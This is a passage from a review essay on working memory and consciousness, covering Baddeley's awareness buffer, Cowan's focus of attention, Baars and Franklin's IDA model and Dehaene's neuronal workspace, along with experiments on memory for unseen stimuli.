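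A test for binding must be impossible to pass by remembering features separately. For example, if people saw a red circle and a blue star, the experimenter might show them a red star. Both features are familiar, so only someone who remembers which colour went with which shape will know that the combination is new.

The demanding task impaired memory, but no more for bindings than for features. Hitch and colleagues later pooled five such experiments with 112 participants. The load lowered the proportion of correct answers by 14% for colours, 14% for shapes and 12% for bindings. In their analysis, the data were about twelve times as likely if the three reductions were equal as if they differed.

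They did this analysis in reply to Nelson Cowan and his co-authors, who had argued that the loss for bindings is proportionally larger, since people already remember bindings less well. The two groups disagree partly about the measure. Cowan's group used the rate of correct recognitions minus the rate of false alarms, which is zero for someone who only guesses. Hitch and colleagues object that proportional changes in this score can be extreme for individuals. For example, a participant who drops from 0.05 to −0.05 has lost 200%.

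But the proportion of correct answers has a problem too, because guessing alone gives 50% when half the probes are old. Suppose people get 90% right for colours and 75% for bindings without the load. Drops of 14% and 12% bring them to about 77% and 66%. Their scores above the guessing level then fall by about 32% for colours and 36% for bindings, so the order reverses. With these figures the difference is small on either measure, and colours still lose more in percentage points. The safest conclusion is that the executive plays no large special role in binding a colour to a shape.

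Occupying the executive still did no extra damage to the combination when the experimenters made binding harder. *Attention and binding in visual working memory* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2019) describes versions that separated the shape and the colour in space or time, or showed the shape on a screen and gave the colour as a spoken word. Experiments that compared sentences with unstructured word lists gave the same result for verbal chunks.

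Baddeley's group therefore dropped the assumption. In the revised model, the loop and the sketchpad feed the buffer directly, without going through the executive, and the buffer passively receives combinations that other systems have formed. However, all these tasks used simple material, and none required people to imagine an unfamiliar combination such as an elephant on skates. Hitch and colleagues restrict the conclusion to the kinds of stimuli they tested.

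### Keeping items in mind

The executive turned out to matter for what happens after binding. In *Evidence for two attentional components in visual working memory*, Allen, Baddeley and Hitch (2014) showed students three items one after another, each for a quarter of a second with quarter-second gaps, and tested their memory for one of the items a second later. The students either repeated a two-digit number or counted backwards from it in twos, starting before the first item and continuing until the test.

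In two of the experiments, the students had to decide whether a colour, a shape or a combination had been in the sequence. In the third, they saw one feature, such as the colour red, and had to recall the shape that went with it. The table shows which items the students remembered reliably worse when they counted.

| Experiment | Students | Colours | Shapes | Bindings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, recognition | 24 | First and second | First and second | Second |
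| 2, recognition | 24 | First and second | First and second | First |
| 3, recall from a cue | 26 | Not tested | Not tested | First and second |

Counting never reliably affected memory for the last item. Allen and colleagues infer that a newly seen object enters the buffer automatically and stays there without effort until something else arrives, after which keeping it requires the executive. In eight experiments of this kind by the same group, with 184 participants in total, occupying the executive likewise impaired memory for early items much more than for the last one.

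The results for bindings in the first two experiments are a little untidy, and Allen and colleagues suggest that different groups of students may have concentrated on different items. The third experiment had twice as many usable trials for each position, and its results were clearer. The design also required the first item to be remembered for about two seconds before the test and the final one for only one second, so poorer memory for early items could come partly from the extra time and partly from the items that followed.

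In the third experiment, counting made the students more likely to name a feature that hadn't appeared in the sequence when they recalled either of the two early items, which suggests they had forgotten the item and were guessing. Counting made them mix up the features of different items only when they recalled the middle item. So the executive mostly keeps whole items from being forgotten, and it helps as much with a plain colour as with a coloured shape.

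People can also choose what to keep. When experimenters offered more points for the first item in a list, participants remembered it better and the others worse, with no change in the total. Counting backwards weakened this effect, as expected if the executive is responsible. Further evidence came from showing participants an extra coloured shape after the list and telling them to ignore it. The shape normally impaired memory for the last item most, but when participants had prioritised the first item, it impaired memory for that one as well.

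Hitch and colleagues take this to mean that the episodic buffer holds both an item a person has just seen and an item the person is deliberately keeping in mind, and that both are easy to access and easy to disrupt there. They note that the effect on prioritized items doesn't always appear when the task changes. They also infer from their experiments that the buffer holds only one or two items, while older items remain in the sketchpad, partly broken into separate features.

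### Why the buffer got a new name

Allen, Baddeley and Hitch (2026) renamed the episodic buffer the awareness buffer in *Awareness as the heart of working memory*. They still think it holds episodes, but they chose the new name because they now see its main function as holding what the person is aware of. Baddeley's group had similarly replaced "articulatory loop" with "phonological loop" and "scratchpad" with "sketchpad" in earlier work.

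They had previously equated the buffer with the "focus of attention". That phrase doesn't distinguish what a person is aware of from whatever directs attention, and they want to assign these to different components. They prefer "focus of awareness", a term from the psychologist Robert Logie and his colleagues.

Allen and colleagues describe the central executive as a limited attentional resource for pursuing goals, and the awareness buffer as a limited store. The executive's operations are implicit, but a person becomes aware of their effects when the operations activate something in the buffer. For example, someone rehearsing a phone number hears the digits in their head but isn't aware of the process that brings each one back. In 2025, the same three researchers had instead described executive processes as conscious and explicit. Perhaps they meant that people are aware of what they are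 trying to do, which is compatible with the newer view.

Separating the two also allows awareness to change without the executive's help. A loud bang or a pang of hunger can take over the buffer whatever the person's goals are. In Baddeley's 2000 account, the executive retrieved the buffer's contents through awareness. Now information can enter awareness without executive control, which may be necessary only to keep it there. The new division also fits the example of the elephant playing hockey. The person builds and experiences that image in the buffer, but the buffer doesn't create it.

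In this model, the loop and the sketchpad are outside awareness, but their contents can enter it when they are especially meaningful or salient, or when the person needs them. When someone looks at a drawer full of old batteries, the digits of the phone number can stay in the loop while the batteries occupy the buffer. When the person resumes rehearsing, the digits return to the buffer. Baddeley had earlier assumed that the loop and the sketchpad themselves have a role in conscious images, so this model moves much of their former function to the buffer.

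The experiments on coloured shapes support the new name only indirectly, because they measured accuracy. They show that one or two items have a special status, which Allen and colleagues interpret as awareness, but the participants reported colours and shapes, not what they were conscious of while they waited for the test. The studies of imagery give more direct evidence, because people rated their own experience. In later imagery studies, moving the eyes from side to side, which disrupts the sketchpad, made images of emotional personal memories less vivid and less intense.

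Allen and colleagues cite experiments as evidence that working memory can operate without awareness. In these experiments, which are mainly visual, material that people don't consciously see still influences their behaviour. The results are consistent with the model, since the loop and the sketchpad could hold such material, but they don't show that it is in those stores.

They also discuss attribute amnesia, in which people use a feature of an object to make a response but often can't recall it in a surprise test moments later. They take this as a sign that features people attend to don't always enter or remain in working memory for later report. If the feature never entered the buffer, people can use a feature to respond without being aware of it, but if it entered and was soon lost, the finding shows only that people forgot it.

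Allen and colleagues use "awareness" in a restricted sense. They credit the buffer with access consciousness, which means that its contents are available for reasoning, speech and deliberate action. They think the felt quality of experience probably influences the buffer, but they don't try to explain that quality.

### Is the awareness buffer a global workspace?

Allen and colleagues call the awareness buffer analogous to the conscious workspace in global workspace theories. Both have a small capacity, and goals and outside events together determine what enters them. But Allen and colleagues stress that workspace theories often equate the workspace with working memory as a whole, while their buffer is one component of a larger system that includes nonconscious stores. Persuh and colleagues had already read Baddeley as putting the workspace inside working memory, and the 2026 paper largely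 confirms that reading.

The word "often" is needed because Baars and Franklin, whom Allen and colleagues cite as an example of workspace theory, treat the workspace as a process that working memory tasks draw on.

A global workspace also has to broadcast its contents, and here the analogy with the buffer is less complete. In 2025 Hitch and colleagues compared the executive to the central management of a national government and the buffer to a display of the situation that management is dealing with. Such a display mainly informs the executive, whereas the stage in Baars's theatre metaphor is visible to a whole audience.

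The 2026 version gives the buffer more connections. Allen and colleagues describe it as a hub with two-way links to the specialized stores and long-term memory, and suggest that activation may spread along these links. A phone number in the buffer could then activate the memory of a friend's birth year without any request for a year, which is close to what broadcast would achieve. But they don't claim that everything in the buffer reaches all the receiving processes, and activation could just as well spread to only a few closely related memories. The buffer resembles the workspace in what it contains and how things get in, but the model doesn't specify how widely its contents are shared.

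### Cowan's focus of attention

Cowan has a different account of what lies outside awareness. In his embedded-processes model, first proposed in 1988, working memory consists of the currently active part of long-term memory, together with a focus of attention that can hold only a few items. In *Theories of Consciousness From the Perspective of an Embedded Processes View*, Cowan, Ahmed and colleagues use this model to interpret research on consciousness. People are conscious of what is in the focus. Active memories outside it are unconscious but easy to bring in. Like Baddeley's model, Cowan's includes a central executive that controls attention and is separate from what attention is focused on.

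In Baddeley's model, the person with the phone number keeps the digits in the phonological loop, a separate store for speech, while thinking about batteries. In Cowan's, the digits are active parts of long-term memory. Hitch and colleagues object to Cowan's view partly because some patients, whom Norris also cites, have poor short-term memory but intact long-term memory. They also argue that people can learn things, such as a word in a foreign language, for which they have no existing memory to activate. When Neil Burgess and Hitch built a neural network to learn verbal sequences, they had to add a mechanism for storing new orders of familiar items.

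Cowan accepts that the mind must have some way to record new associations, but thinks this mechanism may be part of learning and memory in general. Norris, whose argument from repeated digits makes a similar point, replied that Cowan's mechanism looks very much like a separate short-term memory. The two sides seem to agree on most of what the mechanism must do but disagree about whether to call it a store.

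Estimates of capacity also differ. Cowan puts the focus of attention at three or four chunks, while Baddeley's group infers one or two items for the buffer. The estimates come from different tasks, and Hitch and colleagues treat the number as an open question. Supporters of rival models, including Cowan and Logie, have tried to settle some of their disagreements by predicting the results of joint experiments. Hitch and colleagues describe the outcome as somewhat inconclusive, which doesn't surprise them because the models were designed to explain the same core findings.

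The two models are now nearly the same, however, in how they relate working memory to consciousness. Allen and colleagues call the awareness buffer and Cowan's focus of attention closely analogous, and they agree with Cowan that working memory is not the same as conscious awareness. Someone who thinks the global workspace is the conscious part of working memory can therefore accept either model without first deciding whether the rest consists of separate stores or activated long-term memory.

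## Baars and Franklin on how the workspace serves working memory

Baddeley's group and Cowan both count what a person is conscious of as part of working memory. Baars instead came to describe working memory as one of several things that depend on the global workspace. He and the computer scientist Stan Franklin used working software to explain how.

### The theatre and the claim about dependence

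In *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, Baars (1988) treated working memory as another name for short-term memory. The book's glossary lists the global workspace separately, but Baars didn't yet fully distinguish the two, since he also called the workspace a working memory whose contents can be broadcast to the whole system.

Baars thought an event must meet five conditions to be conscious, and broadcast was only one of them. The event must also be internally consistent, since contradictory messages quickly cancel each other. It must be informative, meaning that other processors have to adapt to it, which is why people stop noticing a steady hum. It must be accessible to a self-system, roughly a person's most stable goals and assumptions. It may also have to take a perceptual or image-like form, such as inner speech, for some minimum time. In a 2011 preface, Baars complained that many discussions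 of the theory dealt with only a fifth of it.

None of the five conditions requires the person to keep the content for later or do anything with it, so someone can be conscious of a star in the night sky without having any task that involves it.

In Baars's theatre metaphor, working memory is the stage and attention is a spotlight. The actors are thoughts, images and sensations, which compete to enter the spotlight and become conscious. Unconscious processors are the audience, and others work behind the scenes to shape what appears on stage. The director, who represents executive control, is also out of sight. Baars suspected that even the decision to rehearse a phone number may not be entirely conscious.

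The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne had attacked the idea of an inner theatre where experience comes together at a single point in the brain. Baars agreed that no such point exists, but replied that real theatres don't need such a point.

Baars wrote that working memory is "mostly in the dark at any single time", but he thought that whatever enters it, leaves it or is manipulated there apparently has to be conscious. The Wikipedia article *Global workspace theory* quotes him as saying that working memory "is closely associated with conscious experience, though not identical to it".

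In 2003 Baars published a chapter with a bolder title, "Working memory requires conscious processes, not vice versa". His paper with Franklin from the same year gives an argument for the dependence, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People can accurately report every active part of a working memory task, such as taking in the items, rehearsing them, recalling them and responding.
2. Accurate report is the standard sign that something is conscious.
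3. The active parts of working memory tasks are therefore conscious.
4. This is probably no coincidence. The tasks need conscious contents because broadcasting them recruits the unconscious networks that do the detailed work.

The word "active" limits the argument. Baars and Franklin accept that people can't report the details of how they search their memory, and they leave out items that a person is holding but not using.

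### IDA and its nine steps

Baars and Franklin needed to show how a broadcast could recruit anything, or their fourth step would remain only a suggestion. To do this, they used IDA, the Intelligent Distribution Agent, which Franklin's group developed for the US Navy. The Navy employed about 300 people full time to assign sailors to new posts. *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* (Franklin, Baars and colleagues, 2005) reports that IDA negotiated with sailors by email in ordinary English, balanced their wishes against the Navy's requirements, and matched the performance of the human staff.

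IDA is the name of both this software and a broader model of the mind, parts of which the group had not yet programmed. IDA's success at assigning sailors is evidence that the design works for that job, but not that people think the same way. Franklin and colleagues offer the model as a source of hypotheses and don't claim that it predicts the numerical results of experiments.

Small programs called codelets, each of which performs one simple task, do almost all the work in IDA. They operate in a repeating cycle of nine steps. The buffers in the table are preconscious, meaning their contents aren't conscious but can become so.

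| Step | What happens | Stores read | Stores written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Codelets detect features of the input, and a network of concepts settles on an interpretation | Sensory and perceptual memory | None |
| 2. Storing the percept | The interpretation and some of the data enter the buffers | None | Preconscious buffers |
| 3. Local associations | The buffers' contents serve as cues that bring back related memories | Preconscious buffers, transient episodic memory, long-term memory | Preconscious buffers |
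| 4. Competition | Attention codelets gather contents into coalitions, which compete for the workspace | Preconscious buffers, with the retrieved associations | None |
| 5. Broadcast | The winning coalition's content goes to all codelets | Global workspace | Transient episodic memory, perceptual memory |
| 6. Recruitment | Codelets that can use the content respond | The broadcast content | None |
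| 7. Setting goals | Some of these codelets start a plan, or fill in the details of one | The broadcast content, stored skills | The current plan |
| 8. Choosing an action | IDA selects one behaviour | The current plans | None |
| 9. Acting | Codelets carry out the behaviour, and one of them checks for the expected result | None | Preconscious buffers, if the action is internal |

IDA uses both query-based retrieval and broadcast. In step 3, the buffers' contents act as a query, and the matching memories return only to the buffers. In step 5, IDA broadcasts one content to every codelet. The codelets that can use the content respond on their own, so IDA doesn't have to work out in advance which ones can help with a problem. Baars and Franklin regard this as the main benefit of consciousness.

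Baars and Franklin estimate that a full cycle takes at least 200 milliseconds. Cycles can overlap, so as many as twenty could run per second, but the workspace can hold only one content at a time.

Baars and Franklin match steps 4 to 9 of IDA's cycle to Baddeley's central executive. These steps include the conscious broadcast, so the executive has a much wider role than in the awareness-buffer model, where Allen and colleagues separate the system that controls attention from the contents a person is aware of.

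### Remembering a number for thirty seconds

Baars and Franklin apply the cycle to a person who sees a seven-digit phone number and has to remember it for thirty seconds. Their example is a theoretical account of what a human mind might do.

In the first cycle, the number and the request to remember it enter the preconscious buffers. The search for associations probably finds nothing relevant unless the person already knows the number. An attention codelet then brings the number and the request to consciousness through a broadcast, which also leaves a copy in transient episodic memory. Other codelets respond with a plan to comply, and the person says "yes".

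The person then hears their own "yes", which enters the buffers as a new percept. It cues transient episodic memory, which returns the phone number. The next broadcast contains both the "yes" and the number. This time codelets respond with a plan to rehearse, and they carry it out internally, so the person says the number silently.

The silently spoken number goes into the part of the buffers that corresponds to the phonological loop, much as a heard voice would. This inner speech stays unconscious until an attention codelet gets it broadcast. The broadcast leaves another copy in transient episodic memory and prompts the person to say the number silently again. The process repeats until the thirty seconds are up. A different behaviour from the same plan then makes the person say the number aloud.

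In Baddeley's model, rehearsal refreshes a fading trace in the phonological loop. Baars and Franklin describe rehearsal as a much longer circuit, in which the number passes from a buffer to the workspace, prompts an action and returns to the buffer as inner speech. If the person briefly thinks about a drawer full of batteries, the workspace broadcasts the batteries instead of the number a few times, while the number remains in the buffer and in transient episodic memory.

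Franklin and colleagues assume roughly five conscious cycles per second, which would allow about 150 broadcasts in thirty seconds. The example treats the whole number as the content of one broadcast, but a single repetition would need several, perhaps one for each group of digits. Saying seven digits silently takes much longer than a fifth of a second, and Baars and colleagues later put the capacity of a conscious moment at one to four unrelated items. Something would also have to keep the groups in order, a requirement Norris raised for any account of short-term memory, but the example doesn't explain what.

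### What each store holds

The word "memory" covers several stores in IDA, and the phone number can be in more than one at once:

- The preconscious buffers hold recent percepts, images and inner speech for a few seconds. They make up IDA's "working memory" module and correspond to Baddeley's phonological loop and visuospatial sketchpad.
- The buffers' contents and the associations retrieved in step 3 together form a larger pool, which Baars and Franklin liken to the episodic buffer. The associations use the buffers' own storage, so they fade just as fast.
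- The global workspace holds the content of one winning coalition for a single broadcast. Baars and colleagues estimate that this lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds in the brain.
- Transient episodic memory keeps a copy of each conscious content, which decays over hours.
- Long-term memory holds facts and personal experiences, some of them for decades. New ones come from whatever has not yet decayed in transient episodic memory, in a transfer that takes place outside the cycle.

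Baars and Franklin's comparison with the episodic buffer conflicts with Baddeley's view that the buffer's contents are conscious. Most candidates in the buffer's counterpart in IDA never become conscious because they lose the competition in step 4. Baddeley's buffer corresponds more closely to the global workspace if awareness is its defining feature, but their comparison works better if the buffer's main purpose is to combine new information with old memories.

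Unusually, Franklin and colleagues attribute working memory's small capacity to consciousness rather than to the buffers. They reason that the simple processors that receive a broadcast couldn't handle a long message. This may be true of healthy people, but the very small span of Shallice and Warrington's patient suggests that a store can also impose a limit.

### Transient episodic memory

Franklin and colleagues introduced transient episodic memory partly to explain how people remember where they parked this morning. The buffers lose this information within seconds, and long-term memory contains so many similar occasions that they merge into a general memory of parking. Transient episodic memory decays within hours or a day, so it holds far fewer similar events that could be mixed up.

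IDA's version uses a modified form of Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory. In the basic design, each memory is a string of 1,000 ones and zeros. The system has about a million storage locations, each with 1,000 counters, and writes each memory to roughly 1,000 of those locations. A one raises the corresponding counter by 1, and a zero lowers it by 1. To read a memory, the system pools the counters at locations near the cue and takes the majority value for each position.

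The vote can produce a memory that matches no actual experience. Suppose memories were only three digits long and 110, 101 and 011 all went to the same locations. Each position would receive two ones and one zero, so every counter would be at +1 and the system would return 111, which matches none of the originals. This is similar to the blending in LeCun's key-value memory, and transient episodic memory is probably the part of IDA that most resembles his module. To clean up an answer from a partial or noisy cue, the system can use the answer as a new cue and repeat until the result stops changing.

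Rehearsal fits this design well, since every repetition writes the phone number again and makes it harder for other memories to override it. It's less clear why people need to rehearse. If the first broadcast leaves a copy that lasts for hours, people shouldn't forget an unrehearsed number within 20 seconds. Baars and Franklin don't discuss this, but perhaps one broadcast leaves too weak a trace, or the person has no cue that would bring the number back.

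Amnesia raises another problem. Franklin and colleagues tentatively place transient episodic memory in the hippocampal system, which is damaged in many people with severe amnesia. But a few of the amnesic patients Baddeley discussed could recall a long paragraph immediately after hearing it. If these patients have lost transient episodic memory, their recall must come from the preconscious buffers, perhaps with help from older knowledge. The buffers would then have to hold more than the loop and the sketchpad do in Baddeley's model.

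### From IDA to LIDA

Franklin and colleagues also proposed that a person learns from each broadcast. In their account, whenever a concept appears in conscious content, its resting activation in perceptual memory increases slightly. Weak activation fades quickly, while strong activation hardly fades at all. Someone who shakes a stranger's hand at a party might be conscious of the stranger for only a dozen cycles and fail to recognise them a few weeks later. A ten-minute conversation would allow about 3,000 cycles and leave a much stronger trace.

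Skills would change in a similar way. After an action, a codelet tries to bring the result to consciousness, and the broadcast then adjusts the activation of the codelets that carried out the action.

Franklin's group made this kind of learning central to IDA's successor, LIDA, in which the L stands for "Learning". LIDA keeps the broadcast but groups the steps of the cycle into three phases: understanding the situation, attending to part of it, and acting and learning. The group also came to call the preconscious part of the system the "Workspace", which is still a confusing name because LIDA has a separate Global Workspace. The system assembles its current understanding of a situation in the Workspace, and only the part that wins the competition enters the Global Workspace.

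A broadcast supports learning as well as working memory. The same broadcast that lets a person rehearse a phone number also updates what they can recognise, what they can do and what they may remember tomorrow. Franklin and colleagues even say that all memory systems rely on conscious cognition to be updated. This helps explain why Baars and Franklin treat the workspace as more than a part of working memory.

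### Does accurate report show that consciousness is needed?

The first three steps of Baars and Franklin's argument show that conscious contents accompany the active parts of a task, but not that the task needs them. Consciousness might be like a printer's display, which can accurately report each stage of a print job even if the printer would work just as well with the display switched off. To show that the task needs conscious contents, someone would have to remove consciousness, leave everything else in place and see whether performance suffers.

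Baars had considered this kind of objection in 1988, when he argued against epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no function. He pointed out that people lose many abilities when something becomes unconscious through habituation, distraction, anaesthesia or masking (hiding a stimulus by showing another just before or after it). This evidence is more relevant than reports alone because it compares performance with and without consciousness. But these methods also change other things. A masked word usually produces weaker brain activity than a visible one, and anaesthesia affects much of the brain, so it's hard to know whether the loss of consciousness caused the loss of ability.

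The premise may also be true by definition. Psychologists usually test working memory by asking people to report what they remember, which guarantees that recall will be reportable. If someone found a stage of the task that people couldn't report, Baars and Franklin could classify it as an unconscious routine recruited by the active parts, as they do with memory search. They would need a way to identify the active parts without asking whether people can report them.

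A person who has been thinking about batteries can still report the phone number when asked, but this doesn't mean the number was conscious before the question. Baars's 1988 definition was stricter than the one in the 2003 argument, because it required the person to report the event accurately and also to claim that it had been conscious. Most people would probably make that claim about rehearsing a number, but not about every moment of remembering it.

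In Baars and Franklin's other example, the dependence looks less complete. A person has to say whether their front doorknob is on the left or the right. The question brings back an image of the door, and a broadcast makes the image conscious. The person focuses on the doorknob, and another broadcast makes the result conscious. Codelets then compose and speak the answer, and the person becomes conscious of the answer only on hearing it. The example shows that one active part of the task, choosing a response, can be finished before its result is conscious. It doesn't refute the argument, because the image was conscious.

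IDA can also act without a new broadcast. When a sequence of actions is highly practised, each action triggers the next, and the system skips the first five steps of the cycle. Most adults have silently repeated phone numbers many times, so by the model's logic at least part of the rehearsal could become automatic, with broadcasts needed mainly to start it, stop it or deal with an interruption.

The "not vice versa" in Baars's title is also hard to reconcile with IDA. Every percept has to enter the preconscious buffers before it can compete for the workspace, and Baars and Franklin identify these buffers with Baddeley's loop and sketchpad. Even the sight of a star would therefore pass through part of working memory before becoming conscious. Baars could reply that working memory means the whole system for carrying out a task, including rehearsal and control, and that consciousness doesn't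 require all of that. This reading makes the title defensible, but consciousness and the parts of working memory still depend on each other.

The argument seems strongest for tasks that are new to the person. Someone converting a phone number to international format for the first time must combine the digits, a rule about leading zeros and a country code without a practised routine for connecting them. A broadcast would be a good way to bring these together. The argument is much weaker for simply keeping seven digits available, since the model's own buffers can do this unconsciously for a few seconds. A more direct test would be whether people can hold or manipulate something they say they never saw.

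## Dehaene's neuronal workspace and memory for things not seen

Since 2011 several research groups have tested whether people can remember things they say they never saw. Typically, the experimenter flashes a stimulus for a fraction of a second, hides it with a mask, waits a few seconds and then asks about it. People tend to answer better than chance even when they report having seen nothing.

These results are a problem for an early claim by Stanislas Dehaene, a French neuroscientist who developed Baars's global workspace into a theory about neurons. Dehaene argued that people can keep information active over time only if they are conscious of it. He now thinks a memory can go silent, leave consciousness and come back.

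### A workspace made of neurons

Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, accept Baars's picture of many specialised processors that work unconsciously and in parallel, and propose that "workspace neurons" with long-range connections link them. These neurons are especially common in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and in the nearby anterior cingulate. They connect at least five kinds of system: perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention.

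Only some workspace neurons are active at any moment, so the workspace has no fixed border. It also doesn't need its own copy of the information. If areas that process speech sounds represent a phone number, the representation stays in those areas, and workspace neurons amplify it until other systems can use it.

The amplification works as a loop in which active processors excite workspace neurons, which send back signals that strengthen the processors' activity. Once started, the loop can continue after the stimulus has gone. Activity from a very brief stimulus can travel through many processors and even begin to prepare a hand movement, but it dies out before the loop starts.

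Dehaene and Naccache illustrated this with a small simulated network. A short input passed through a chain of processors and barely affected the workspace. A slightly longer input caused ignition, in which both the workspace and the processors suddenly jumped to a high level of activity and stayed there. In his early 2026 lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene says that ignition lasts at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, and longer if the person needs to process the content further.

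In Baars and Franklin's IDA, a broadcast is brief, and something else has to store the phone number until the next broadcast. Dehaene's workspace can hold the number for as long as the loop keeps running, so it stores information as well as broadcasting it. This makes it much closer to working memory.

### The 2001 claim about maintenance

Dehaene and Naccache tentatively proposed that people need consciousness to keep information active for more than a moment. By "active" they meant that neurons encode the information in their current firing, so that it can immediately influence the systems those neurons connect to.

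They drew on several kinds of experiment. A masked word can speed up a person's response to a related word, but only for a few hundred milliseconds. In monkeys, neurons that respond to faces fire for up to 350 milliseconds when a face is shown briefly without a mask. If a mask follows the face, they fire for only about 50 milliseconds, even though the face is on the screen for the same length of time.

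The Müller-Lyer illusion provided a less obvious example. Two objects of the same length look different, yet people who reach for one immediately open their fingers to roughly the right width. If they have to wait before reaching, the illusion starts to affect their grip. The accurate measurement guides the hand without becoming conscious, and it is lost during the delay.

In a footnote, Dehaene and Naccache allowed for another kind of memory. They suggested that unseen stimuli may leave latent traces, for instance as changes in synapses, the connections between neurons. This would explain why some unconscious effects last much longer than a few hundred milliseconds. The traces would be unconscious, because in this theory only information in neural firing can enter the workspace. The footnote makes the 2001 claim compatible with much of what came later, but it gave readers little reason to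 expect that someone could use such a trace to answer a question about a particular stimulus seconds afterwards.

### An unseen grating

*Working memory without consciousness* (Soto, Mäntylä and Silvanto, 2011) challenged the common assumption that working memory operates only on conscious information. The researchers briefly showed people a grating (a blurry patch of stripes) and then masked it. Two to five seconds later, participants saw another grating and had to say which way it was rotated relative to the first. They also rated their awareness of the first grating from 1 (none) to 4.

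When people gave a rating of 1, they were right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, according to the figure that Gambarota, Luria and colleagues (2026) used to plan a similar experiment in *Tracking the Unconscious*. Soto and colleagues' evidence was purely behavioural, so it couldn't show how the brain had stored the grating.

A modest number of mistaken ratings could produce an effect this small. Suppose people answer correctly on 90% of the trials where they see the grating and guess on the rest. They would be correct on 58% of the trials they rated 1 if they had seen the grating on one in five of them.

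Vadillo, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect*, repeated the experiment in 19 laboratories with 531 participants, who each completed 720 trials with a two-second delay. Accuracy on unseen trials was 55%. The researchers also measured detection sensitivity, which is how well each person could tell trials with an original grating from trials without one. People with higher sensitivity remembered somewhat better (a correlation of 0.228), as expected if some of the memory came from gratings they had faintly seen.

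However, the line fitted to these data predicts an accuracy of 52.1% for someone with no sensitivity, which is significantly above chance. Errors in measuring sensitivity could artificially raise this number by flattening the line. Vadillo and colleagues answer that their measures were highly reliable. In a catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Working memory without consciousness* records the outcome as "mixed", which seems fair. The effect is probably real, but for people who can't detect the grating it amounts to about two extra correct answers in a hundred.

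### An unseen square

With only two possible answers, it's hard to distinguish a weak memory from a lucky guess. Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues, including Dehaene, therefore used 20 possible answers in *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* (2017). They flashed a square at one of 20 positions on a circle and then masked it. Participants waited 2.5 to 4 seconds, picked the position and rated the square's visibility from 1 (not seen) to 4 (clearly seen). One trial in five had no square. On half of the trials, a clearly visible second square appeared during the delay as a distraction.

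The 17 participants picked the exact position on 69.1% of the trials where they had seen at least a glimpse of the square. On the trials they rated 1, meaning unseen, they were right 22.4% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Many of their errors on these trials were close, and about half of all their answers fell within two positions of the square, compared with 25% for guessing. The distraction made no reliable difference.

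In another experiment, 21 people had to remember one or five digits along with the square. They picked the exact position of unseen squares on 25.6% of trials and were about as accurate after four seconds as with no delay. Holding five digits instead of one made their answers about unseen squares less precise but didn't affect their answers about seen ones. Memory for unseen positions must therefore share some resource with the system that holds digits, even though it still works while that system is busy.

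The same laboratory then tested memory for more than one item. In *Temporal-order information can be maintained in non-conscious working memory*, Trübutschek, Marti and Dehaene (2019) asked 38 people to remember the positions of two squares and the order in which they appeared for 2.5 seconds. Participants showed some memory for the order even when they hadn't seen the squares.

In the 2017 study, Trübutschek and colleagues also used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of active neurons. For comparison, participants did a version of the task in which they rated the square but didn't have to remember it. In both versions, seen squares caused a sudden rise in activity after about 300 milliseconds, consistent with ignition.

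Seen squares also weakened the brain's alpha and beta rhythms, which run at 8 to 30 cycles per second. This drop was temporary when people only rated the square, but lasted throughout the delay when they had to remember it. Unseen squares produced no comparable drop, even when people later chose the right position.

When people had seen the square, its position was detectable in the MEG signal for about 0.8 seconds and intermittently after that. The position disappeared from the signal after about half a second if they hadn't seen it. Participants could therefore pick the right position a few seconds after its last measurable trace.

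The recordings only partly supported the idea that conscious working memory is prolonged perception. A program trained to tell seen from unseen trials in the rating task could also do so in the memory task, but only for about the first second. After that, the brain seems to hold a seen square differently.

### How a memory could survive without firing

Trübutschek and colleagues explained their results with activity-silent memory, in which synapses hold the information while the neurons are quiet. They adapted a model that Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks published in 2008.

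Neurons signal to each other by releasing a chemical, neurotransmitter, at their synapses. In the model, each signal has two effects on a synapse. It raises the probability that the next signal will release neurotransmitter, *u*, and it uses up some of the available supply, *x*. The strength of the synapse is proportional to *u* × *x*. As the supply recovers while *u* is still high, the synapse becomes stronger than it was before. A memory of the square could then work as follows:

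1. The square excites the neurons that prefer its position, and the synapses between them become stronger.
2. The mask cuts this activity short. The neurons stop firing, but their synapses stay stronger for a few seconds.
3. At the end of the delay, all the neurons receive the same recall signal. Those with strengthened synapses excite each other more than the rest do, so the position returns as a pattern of firing.

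The simulation used a decay constant of four seconds, so about 47% of the extra strength is left after three seconds and less than 1% after 20 seconds. This would roughly fit how long people remember a phone number they don't rehearse, though the match could be a coincidence. If the neurons fire again during the delay, their synapses regain strength, so rehearsal could make the memory last longer.

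The recall signal in this model contains nothing to compare with a key, so it differs from the query a key-value memory receives. The network returns whatever its synapses favour at the time. To retrieve one of several silent memories, the brain would need a more specific signal.

Trübutschek and colleagues simulated masks of different strengths. With a weak mask, the neurons spontaneously fired again during the delay and recall was nearly perfect. With a strong mask, they stayed silent until the recall signal. At a strength in between, with random noise added, 2,035 of 4,000 runs had spontaneous firing. The others stayed silent and gave answers that were less accurate but still better than chance. This resembles the difference between seen and unseen squares. The simulations show that one mechanism could produce both, but not that the participants' brains used it.

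Recordings from monkeys provide more direct evidence. In another 2026 lecture, *Relation entre conscience et mémoire de travail*, Dehaene describes a 2024 experiment by Matthew Panichello and his co-workers in which three monkeys remembered a location for about 1.5 seconds. When the recordings were averaged over many trials, prefrontal neurons seemed to fire throughout the delay. But on single trials, they switched together between an "on" state, from which the researchers could read the location, and an "off" state with no readable information. The strength of the connections between neurons also depended on which location the monkey was remembering.

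Panichello's group recorded hundreds of neurons at once. This makes it less likely that other neurons in the area they studied were still holding a memory when it disappeared from one electrode, as sceptics had suggested may happen, though neurons elsewhere in the brain could have kept firing. The monkeys could easily see the locations, so silent memory isn't limited to things that don't reach consciousness.

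Gambarota and colleagues think that active firing also supports memory for unseen things, at least in the first second or so. They recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes while 24 people tried to remember a masked grating for 1.3 seconds. When participants reported that they hadn't seen the grating's orientation, they answered correctly on about 56% of trials.

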